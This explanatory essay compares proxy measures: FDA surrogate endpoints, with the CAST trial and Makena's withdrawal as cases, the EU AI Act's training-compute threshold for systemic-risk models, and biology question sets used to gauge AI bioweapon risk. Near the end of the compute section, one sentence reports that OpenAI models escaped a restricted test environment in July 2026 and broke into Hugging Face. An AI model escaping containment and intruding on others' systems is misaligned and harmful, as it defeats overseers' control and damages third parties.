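The target trait in drug approval is benefit to patients, who should live longer, feel better or function better. With a new cancer drug, for example, this can take years to show, so a regulator has no equivalent of the HIV test that a blood service can run on every donation before using it. Companies therefore often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, a substitute outcome that changes sooner, such as whether tumours shrink or heartbeats become regular. The FDA has rules for checking some surrogates after relying on them.

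*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome. When a treatment changes the surrogate, that change must predict how the outcome will change. For example, people with nicotine-stained fingers are more likely to get lung cancer, but cleaning off the stains does not lower their risk. The FDA calls a surrogate validated when a body of evidence shows that it reliably predicts the effect of treatment on the outcome. Lower LDL cholesterol is a validated surrogate for a lower risk of heart attacks and strokes. The distance a patient can walk in six minutes, which companies use in trials for several rare diseases, lacks such evidence.

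### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Survivors may then have extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* quotes the standard account that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. So it seemed that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would prevent sudden deaths.

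The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this reasoning. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. According to the registry record, Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, patients first took the drugs openly, and only those who responded entered the main trial. There they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. So everyone who received a drug in the main trial had already had fewer extra beats, the surrogate outcome, while taking it.

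In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The final count, after an average of ten months, was as follows.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

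The totals also appear in NEJM Clinician (1991). The American College of Cardiology's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), estimates that 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after a year, compared with 95% on placebo. The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the researchers stopped it too because of excess deaths.

A doctor treating one patient could not have noticed that the drugs raised the risk of death. The heart monitor would show fewer extra beats, and if the patient then died, the doctor would naturally blame the damaged heart. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died. At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 would have died, so the drugs probably caused about 37 of the deaths, but nobody could tell which ones. Counting extra beats measured one effect of the drugs, but not whatever else they did to the heart, which the researchers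 could not explain.

Randomised trials are the most direct way to check such a proxy, and researchers have since used them to check biology tests of AI models. However, a drug trial's results apply only to the kind of patient it studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts the warning against giving the drug to people whose hearts were damaged by a heart attack, but argues that doctors extended the warning to other heart diseases that CAST had not studied.

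### Useful drugs that a surrogate would reject

A surrogate can also make a helpful drug look harmful. Beta-blockers slow the heart and weaken its contractions, which seems dangerous for a patient with heart failure. Anyone who judged them by how strongly the heart pumped in the first days would have rejected them. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* attributes the wide use of beta-blockers for heart failure to unexpected findings from clinical trials, which can measure hard outcomes such as death.

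There are probably other drugs like this that nobody knows about. A company whose drug fails on the surrogate has little reason to pay for a longer trial that might show the surrogate was wrong. Drugs that wrongly pass are easier to find, because patients take them and researchers can count the deaths.

### Approving first and confirming later

In 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, the FDA created *accelerated approval*. It allows the agency to approve a drug for a serious condition with few good treatments if the drug affects an unvalidated surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The agency may also rely on an *intermediate clinical endpoint*, an outcome that matters to patients but is not the final one. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to verify the benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the FDA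 may withdraw the approval but is not legally required to.

The FDA's drug centre had granted 333 accelerated approvals by June 2025, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025).

The case for the pathway is that some patients will die before a survival trial ends. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit it with giving patients earlier access to the first HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck says the pathway made the cancer drug Keytruda available about three years earlier. For very rare diseases, a large trial may never be possible. Fewer than 150 people in the United States, for example, are living with Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart.

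Defenders of surrogates can also point out that survival is an imperfect criterion. When patients in the control group get worse, doctors often switch them to the new drug, which makes survival in the two groups more similar even if the drug works. This is a good reason to interpret a failed trial carefully, but it doesn't justify a drug that makes patients die sooner.

### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on one main trial, in which fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*). The trial did not show that the babies were healthier, and was not designed to. The FDA judged that fewer early births were reasonably likely to mean healthier babies, and required a second trial to verify this.

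The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women and found no significant effect on births before 35 weeks or on the babies' deaths and illnesses. Unlike the heart drugs, which did suppress extra beats, Makena had no confirmed effect on its proxy, so nobody learned whether fewer early births would have meant healthier babies. Even the one adviser who later voted that Makena worked called the first trial "very problematic", because so many women on the placebo had delivered early.

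The FDA took more than twelve years to approve Makena, learn this and remove it.

| Period | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to October 2020 | 9 years 8 months | The second trial, and the FDA's decision to propose withdrawal |
| October to December 2020 | 2 months | The company asked for a hearing and for more time to submit its data |
| December 2020 to August 2021 | 8 months | The FDA considered the request and granted a hearing |
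| August 2021 to October 2022 | 14 months | The two sides disputed documents and procedure, and the FDA assembled a panel of advisers |
| October 2022 to April 2023 | 6 months | The presiding officer reported, both sides could reply, and the FDA decided |

Approval probably slowed the second trial. Once a drug is on sale, few people want to risk getting a placebo. Most of the women in this trial lived outside the United States. The patient representative on the panel said that if Makena were on the market and she were offered a place in a trial, she "would find a way to get it".

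The withdrawal procedure gave the company 15 days to request a hearing and 30 more to submit its evidence, but it set no comparable deadlines for the FDA. Its acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, had worked on Makena earlier and recused herself, so the chief scientist took over her role. Witten then spent a year settling disputes before the hearing could start.

The maker, Covis, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk and that Makena might still help a high-risk group. It wanted to keep selling the drug to that group while it ran another trial. It also warned that withdrawal would lead pharmacies to mix their own versions under looser standards, and would hurt minority women most, since they have more premature births. FDA staff replied that Covis had picked its favourable analyses after seeing the data, and that when they repeated one of those analyses on the first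 trial, it gave a different result.

The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not verified a benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during a new study. Several stressed that nobody had proved the drug useless, but the law required evidence that it worked.

The FDA (2023) withdrew its approval of Makena and its eight generic versions on 6 April. Fortune (2023) reported that the agency had never before formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on early data. In 2011 the agency had revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer over the maker's objections, but Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers.

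### How cancer drugs have fared

Most accelerated approvals in recent years have been for cancer drugs. In April 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff published a study in *JAMA* of 46 approved uses of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. Twenty (43%) had been shown to help patients live longer or improve their quality of life. Another 19 showed no such improvement and seven had no results, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024).

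AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the FDA had withdrawn 22% of the 46, or about ten, so at least nine of the 19 had kept their approval. This is possible partly because the confirmatory trial can itself use a surrogate. Of the 48 conversions to regular approval the study examined, 29 relied on one. A drug first approved for shrinking tumours may gain regular approval for delaying their growth, without anyone showing that it helps patients live longer.

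The pathway's value depends on how much the successful drugs achieve. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated this for about 179,000 older Americans who received drugs approved through the pathway during the early access period. About 45% received a drug that extends survival, and they gained about 76,000 years of life in total, or roughly 11 months each. Another 17% took a drug for a use whose approval the FDA later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare, the public insurer, an extra $20.1 billion.

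Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. The FDA could have kept most of the benefit while approving far fewer drugs, but it would have been hard to know in advance which three to keep. The agency did have some clues. Drug makers, insurers and others whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed thought that a large effect on the surrogate predicted success and a small one predicted failure. Raising the cutoff to require a larger effect, however, would wrongly reject some useful drugs.

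*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable, finding that patients on most of the drugs studied did better than patients on existing treatments. But most of the researchers work for Genentech, which makes drugs approved this way, and patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, so those on the new drugs may have differed in other ways.

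### The 2022 law and its use

Congress changed the rules in December 2022, but the law exempted withdrawals already under way, including Makena's. Federal inspectors had found that 35 of 104 unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some companies had not enrolled any patients a year after approval.

The FDA can now insist that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also shortened the withdrawal procedure. The FDA first used the new procedure in a contested case against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, and took seven months, compared with 30 months for Makena.

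The requirement to start trials early looks like the most useful change. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) found that companies finished confirmatory trials faster if they had begun them before approval. This may be partly because better-organised companies start early, but starting early also avoids having to recruit patients who can already get the drug. The FDA proposed in January 2025 that a trial should count as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has begun enrolling and is making progress. Clinical Leader (2026) noted that, as of May 2026, the agency had still not finalised its main guidance on the reformed pathway.

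The FDA has made exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome because the drug strengthened patients' knee muscles, although the company did not have to start enrolling for its confirmatory trial until early 2026. The company had planned to pay for that trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so strictly requiring enrollment to start before approval might have ended the project.

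Companies have not publicly fought most withdrawals in 2025 and 2026. Ocaliva, a liver drug, failed its confirmatory trial in 2024 but stayed on sale while the FDA considered more data. In 2025 the agency found further safety problems and asked the maker to withdraw it, and the maker agreed. The FDA's *Withdrawn* list of cancer approvals has no entry dated 2025. On 30 September 2026 the agency withdrew approval for one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca because patients in its confirmatory trial had not lived longer (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). By April 2026 companies had contested only three withdrawals in the pathway's history, so the faster procedure probably works mainly as a threat that leads companies to agree to withdrawals.

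The FDA has also bypassed its own procedure. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the agency gave it regular approval for patients who could walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded in 2025 that the maker, Sarepta, stop shipping it. Parents protested, and the agency let treatment resume for patients who could walk.

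Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's cancer chief, said in Pink Sheet's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval* that a failed trial should not lead to automatic withdrawal, and that the agency should explain better why it sometimes leaves a drug on sale. His first point is sound when the trial was too small or many control patients switched drugs, but it also gives every company with a failed trial an argument against withdrawal.

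### A duty to validate without a deadline

Requiring drug makers to run a confirmatory trial produces evidence that often would not exist otherwise, because the maker of a drug that is selling well has little to gain from a trial that might end the sales. Without this requirement, Makena might still be on the market because of its first trial.

But the duty to confirm covers only part of the FDA's reliance on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (2026) describes a study of two decades of approvals for adult cancers. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on surrogate evidence, without the accelerated pathway's duty to confirm. The agency does sometimes refuse such evidence. In November 2026 it declined to approve the lung cancer drug ivonescimab, which had slowed tumour growth but missed its survival goal.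 BioSpace's *Summit’s ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny* reports that the FDA asked for a new trial, and that patients on the drug lived a median of 16.8 months, compared with 14 on placebo. If that difference is real, patients will wait years for a useful drug.

Where the duty does apply, the company profits from delay because it can keep selling the drug until the FDA acts. In 2023 BioWorld reported that the FDA was consulting its advisers about a confirmatory trial for the cancer drugs Folotyn and Beleodaq that was due to take more than 20 years. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of the studies the FDA had ordered after approval were still behind schedule or overdue.

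A deadline for confirming a drug's benefit is not enough if missing it has no consequences. In 2016 the FDA approved another of Sarepta's Duchenne drugs, Exondys 51, because it raised a muscle protein to less than 1% of the normal level, although key staff thought patients would need at least 10%. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory results and still sells the drug.

If approvals expired unless companies delivered their results, delays would hurt the companies instead of the patients. But people would also lose drugs for diseases so rare that no company could finish a trial on time. The FDA could allow more time for those diseases. Under the present rules, by contrast, it has to build a case for withdrawing a drug whatever the reason its trial is late.

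## Training compute as a legal threshold for dangerous AI models

Lawmakers who wrote rules for advanced AI wanted a test they could apply before a company had finished building its model, whereas the FDA relies on surrogate endpoints only after patients have taken the drug. The lawmakers chose *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the company that made such a model has extra duties. US rules have used a threshold ten times higher.

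The underlying worry is *dangerous capability*, a model's ability to cause or enable severe harm, for example by helping someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Nobody can measure this ability before the model exists.

### From operations to risk

An AI model consists mainly of *parameters*, numbers that the training process adjusts little by little as the model works through its data. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. This takes additions and multiplications on numbers with decimal points, which computer scientists call *floating-point operations*, or FLOP. For a language model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, the usual estimate of training compute *C* is

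$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. About 1,000 of these chips would therefore need a year to reach 10²⁵ operations.

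A larger model can store more patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn. Researchers have found that *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts, falls in a regular way as training compute increases. These relationships are called *scaling laws*. Models with a lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. More capable models can also do more damage, because people can misuse them for harder tasks and more people come to rely on them.

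Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the links from compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk are all loose. Models got worse at some tasks as they grew, at least for a while, and other abilities have seemed to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. If the correlation at each link were 0.8, and compute affected risk in no other way, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

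### How the AI Act uses the number

Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has them if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

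The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how a company can contest the presumption. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. In the notice, it may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the company.

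The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

The Commission must change the cutoff when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after algorithms or hardware improve. It can do so through a *delegated act*, which lets it amend details of a law without the need for a new law.

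| Rule | Cutoff in operations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on the AI Act (2025) | 10²³, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, which the company can contest |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, now defunct) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on plans, security and safety tests |
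| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish safety information, heavier if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million |

The American threshold is ten times higher than the European one and covers far fewer models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates from April 2025 that about 30 publicly available models had crossed the European threshold of 10²⁵ and only two had crossed the American threshold of 10²⁶.

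### Models on the wrong side of the line

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to the database that Kumar and Manning use. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR gives the same estimate for Meta's Llama 3 405B. Both estimates are nearly four times the European threshold. But GPT-4o scored only 48% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, while OpenAI's o1 scored 77% at its high-effort setting. A company that released a model like GPT-4o today would have to notify the Commission and argue that the model was no longer among the most advanced.

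However, a model that has fallen behind the best ones can still be dangerous. Heim and Koessler note that some companies with frontier models in 2024 reported finding no dangerous capabilities, and that governments might want to verify this. If the companies were right, the threshold correctly flagged those models as among the most advanced but wrongly flagged them as dangerous. The threshold's error rate therefore depends on which trait it is meant to detect, as with the genetic test in sport.

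A model can also gain impressive abilities while staying well below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then trained a version called R1-Zero to reason through problems, which added about a fifth to the compute used. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 10% to 71%. Skill at mathematics is not a dangerous capability, so this does not prove that a dangerous model fell below the threshold.

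### Why compute predicts less than it did

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published the figures for o1 and R1-Zero in an analysis it wrote with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Google has a stake in the debate because it makes models that these rules cover, but the analysis does not call for abolishing the thresholds.

When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, 90 to 99% of training compute went to *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put more effort into later stages, such as reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through many steps. Epoch's best guess is that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, although OpenAI has not published the figures or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Epoch thinks GPT-4o's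 scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used that compute for more pre-training instead.

Epoch also reports that compute for reasoning training has been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grows four- or fivefold a year. The faster rate, which amounts to at least 250-fold a year, cannot last, but Epoch expects that reasoning training could soon take up most of the total. Simply adding the two together gives every operation equal weight, even though an operation spent on reasoning training can add far more capability than one spent on pre-training.

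Some of the compute that makes a model capable is used to train or run other models. In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% as much training compute. Developers also use existing models to write training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, which Epoch considers an extreme case.

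European rules handle some of this better than the American order did. They count the compute used to generate training text. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission also counts the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose. But better accounting doesn't show how much each kind of compute adds to a model's abilities, which researchers still understand poorly.

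A threshold based on training compute also misses any improvement that happens after training. A model can use more computation on each answer (*inference compute*), which accounts for part of o1's advantage over GPT-4o. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a coding environment. OpenAI's o3 scored much better with tools than without them, although its training compute was the same.

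Epoch has also estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. GPT-5 was the stronger model, so a cutoff between the two would have flagged only the weaker one.

### Reasons to raise the cutoff and reasons to lower it

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a cutoff meant to catch models at that level should fall over time. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the largest training runs keep growing. Heim and Koessler therefore think the cutoff should rise as those runs grow.

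These two aims diverge quickly. Suppose that a cutoff of 10²⁵ was right for both in 2023, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, and that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. By 2026, a cutoff meant to catch the same ability would have fallen to a 27th of its 2023 value, and one meant to follow the frontier would have risen 64-fold. The second would be about 1,700 times the first. The yearly rates are illustrative, but the Commission can't sensibly choose a new number until it decides whether to track a fixed ability or the frontier.

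If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, many more models will exceed it. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% confidence interval), with a median of 165. For 10²⁶, they forecast 45 to 148. They projected how much compute the world would use for AI, estimated the share that would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

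The number of models the EU regulates could be lower or higher than the forecast. Some models in the forecast will never reach the European market, some may count as too specialised, and companies may not have to comply for older models. But the database behind the forecast leaves out less notable models, and a company that heavily modifies someone else's model can itself become subject to the rules. Out-Law News reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, knew of no existing modification large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties.

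Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028. A regulator could plan for that number, but a company would find it harder to know in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend partly on what its competitors had trained.

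Governments have mostly pressed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut it. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

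Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update, and tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

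### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve only as a first-stage filter, and that capability evaluations and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a model needs. They think critics often judge compute thresholds by a standard that doesn't fit this role. They compare their two-stage approach to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and only then carries out a thorough risk assessment.

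A compute threshold can be applied before training starts, because large training runs are expensive and companies plan them carefully enough to estimate the compute in advance. They can then tighten security before there is a valuable model to steal. Capability evaluations and user counts aren't available that early, since they require a model to test or a product that people already use.

Outsiders can also check how much compute was used. The owner of a data centre knows how much a customer has used and can confirm it without seeing the customer's data or model design. Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, because a company that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a less capable model if its algorithms are the same.

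A compute threshold also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the European threshold of 10²⁵ costs tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler assume cheap chip rental and leave out the cost of staff and experiments, which may explain much of the difference. On either estimate, the threshold excludes most start-ups and university groups. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years.

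The European Commission makes a similar argument for the lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which it uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but "the most suitable approach at present". Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines also allow exceptions, such as a model trained with 10²⁴ operations solely to transcribe speech, which exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose. The higher threshold is also based on compute, so it is convenient and imperfect for the same reasons.

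One part of Heim and Koessler's case is weaker now than when they made it. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% for the large models they knew of. R1-Zero has already exceeded that. They also expected later improvements to be incremental and unlikely to let a model match others trained on far more compute. The results of reasoning training make that less certain, and the Act's rule of counting all the compute looks wiser than their proposal.

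### The critics' alternatives

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute was a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the thresholds' purpose and misdescribed the laws that used them. Developments since then support her warning about obsolescence, but they don't refute the defence of thresholds as a filter. A filter can work even if it ranks models poorly, as long as the most dangerous ones fall above the threshold. Epoch thinks the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear in the models with the most compute behind them, but it warns that compute could become a poor guide even to which models are the most capable.

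An alternative is to test capabilities directly. One reply to the Commission's consultation, filed in the German parliament's lobby register as *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, calls capability evaluations the best metric and warns that a compute threshold could cover too many models. It still accepts that compute offers legal certainty in the near term. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is more closely related to risk than compute is, but a filter saves little work if every model must be tested to decide which ones to test. The available tests, such as biology question sets and software tasks, also have validity problems.

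Epoch suggests that lawmakers could instead regulate particular applications of AI or whole companies. Regulating companies avoids arguments about which operations count towards which model. A company that spends heavily on advanced AI would have to manage the risks of everything it builds, including models it uses only internally. But a rule based on a company's size would miss a small developer with an unusually efficient model.

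California combines the two approaches by placing its heaviest duties only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Requiring both conditions can only reduce the number of developers the law flags, so it protects small companies but exempts more of the dangerous models. The European design makes the opposite trade-off, since a model can qualify through either its compute or designation.

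### A filter above the line, close to a verdict below it

For models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the AI Act uses compute mainly as a first-stage filter. A company whose model crosses the line can still release it but must evaluate it, and can argue that the presumption of systemic risk is wrong. Some duties, such as protecting the model from theft, depend on compute alone. Heim and Koessler accept these as a precaution, provided that companies can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

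The second stage is compulsory, unlike the medical examination that most women who failed the Olympic sex test avoided. But the company carries it out itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, politicians and researchers point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including the compute figures. Outsiders can check compute in principle, but only if they are equipped to do it.

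On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, but it won't be able to do this often. Only about 40 people work in its AI safety unit, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, citing the New York Times. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right and the unit does not grow, there will be about four models above the threshold for each staff member by the end of 2028.

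For models below the threshold, the test result is much closer to a final decision. The Act does not require the makers of these models to look for systemic risks, so a dangerous capability might be found only by chance or through someone else's research. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but first it or its scientific panel has to notice the model.

A better threshold would not fix every gap in the law. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uuk, citing the same New York Times report, says it was unclear how far the AI Act applied because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Raising or lowering the threshold would not have changed that exemption.

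The Commission has understandable reasons to keep its current threshold. Companies can tell whether they meet it, no other measure is available as early, and designation provides at least a formal remedy for models the threshold misses. Raising the threshold would reduce the AI Office's workload and please governments that want lighter rules, but the Commission might then have to explain why a harmful model had escaped scrutiny. Lowering it would cover more small developers and many models that pose little risk. If the Commission leaves it unchanged, more models will cross it and the workload will grow, but no one will have to defend a new number.

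A regulator could more easily choose a compute threshold if it paid for independent evaluations of a sample of models above and below the current one. The results would show how often the current threshold misclassifies models and whether moving it would reduce the errors. This would require tests that can detect dangerous capabilities.

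## Biology question sets as a measure of weapons risk

AI developers most often check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it biology questions with known answers. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight developers had published about their biological safety tests. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The target trait is how much a model raises the chance that someone completes a weapon. Question sets are closer to that trait than training compute is, because they concern biology, but a correct answer is still several steps removed from it.

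### From a correct answer to a weapon

Anyone who infers danger from a high score assumes that the model knows the biology and hasn't just memorised leaked answers or learned to spot patterns in how people write test questions. They also assume that someone can get useful advice from the model, carry it out in a laboratory, and obtain materials and equipment that are expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing.

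The model must also provide what researchers call *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift, even if it scores well on the question set.

A hypothetical example shows how poorly a score can reflect the risk. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of working out what to do, a 10% chance of managing it in the laboratory and a 10% chance of getting the equipment unnoticed. The chance of doing all three is 0.5%. A model that made the first step certain would double this to 1%. After that, better answers to knowledge questions could not raise the risk further unless the model also helped with the practical steps.

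Sceptics think most amateurs would fail at the practical steps. They stress *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. Ho and Berg think the sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of physical skill, because expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They also note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of cold war weapons programmes, raises a different problem. She points out in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

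### What the three question sets ask

The *Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy* (WMDP) benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was designed to help researchers make models "unlearn" such knowledge. Ho and Berg think many of its questions look like a science quiz.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover interpreting figures, working with DNA sequences and planning laboratory procedures. In one part, the question writers inserted errors into published procedures and asked the model to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people really make, and an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

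The Virology Capabilities Test was made by SecureBio, a non-profit. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. The writers tried to choose problems whose answers are not on the internet. Ho and Berg consider it much more informative than the other two because it tests practical knowledge that experts rarely write down.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22% on questions from their own specialities, partly because they had to identify every correct statement in a list. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 80% of the time would get the whole list right only about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts in early 2025, and by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

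By mid-2025, models were scoring close to the maximum on WMDP and LAB-Bench, so these tests can no longer distinguish one leading model from another.

### The "cannot rule out" decisions of 2025

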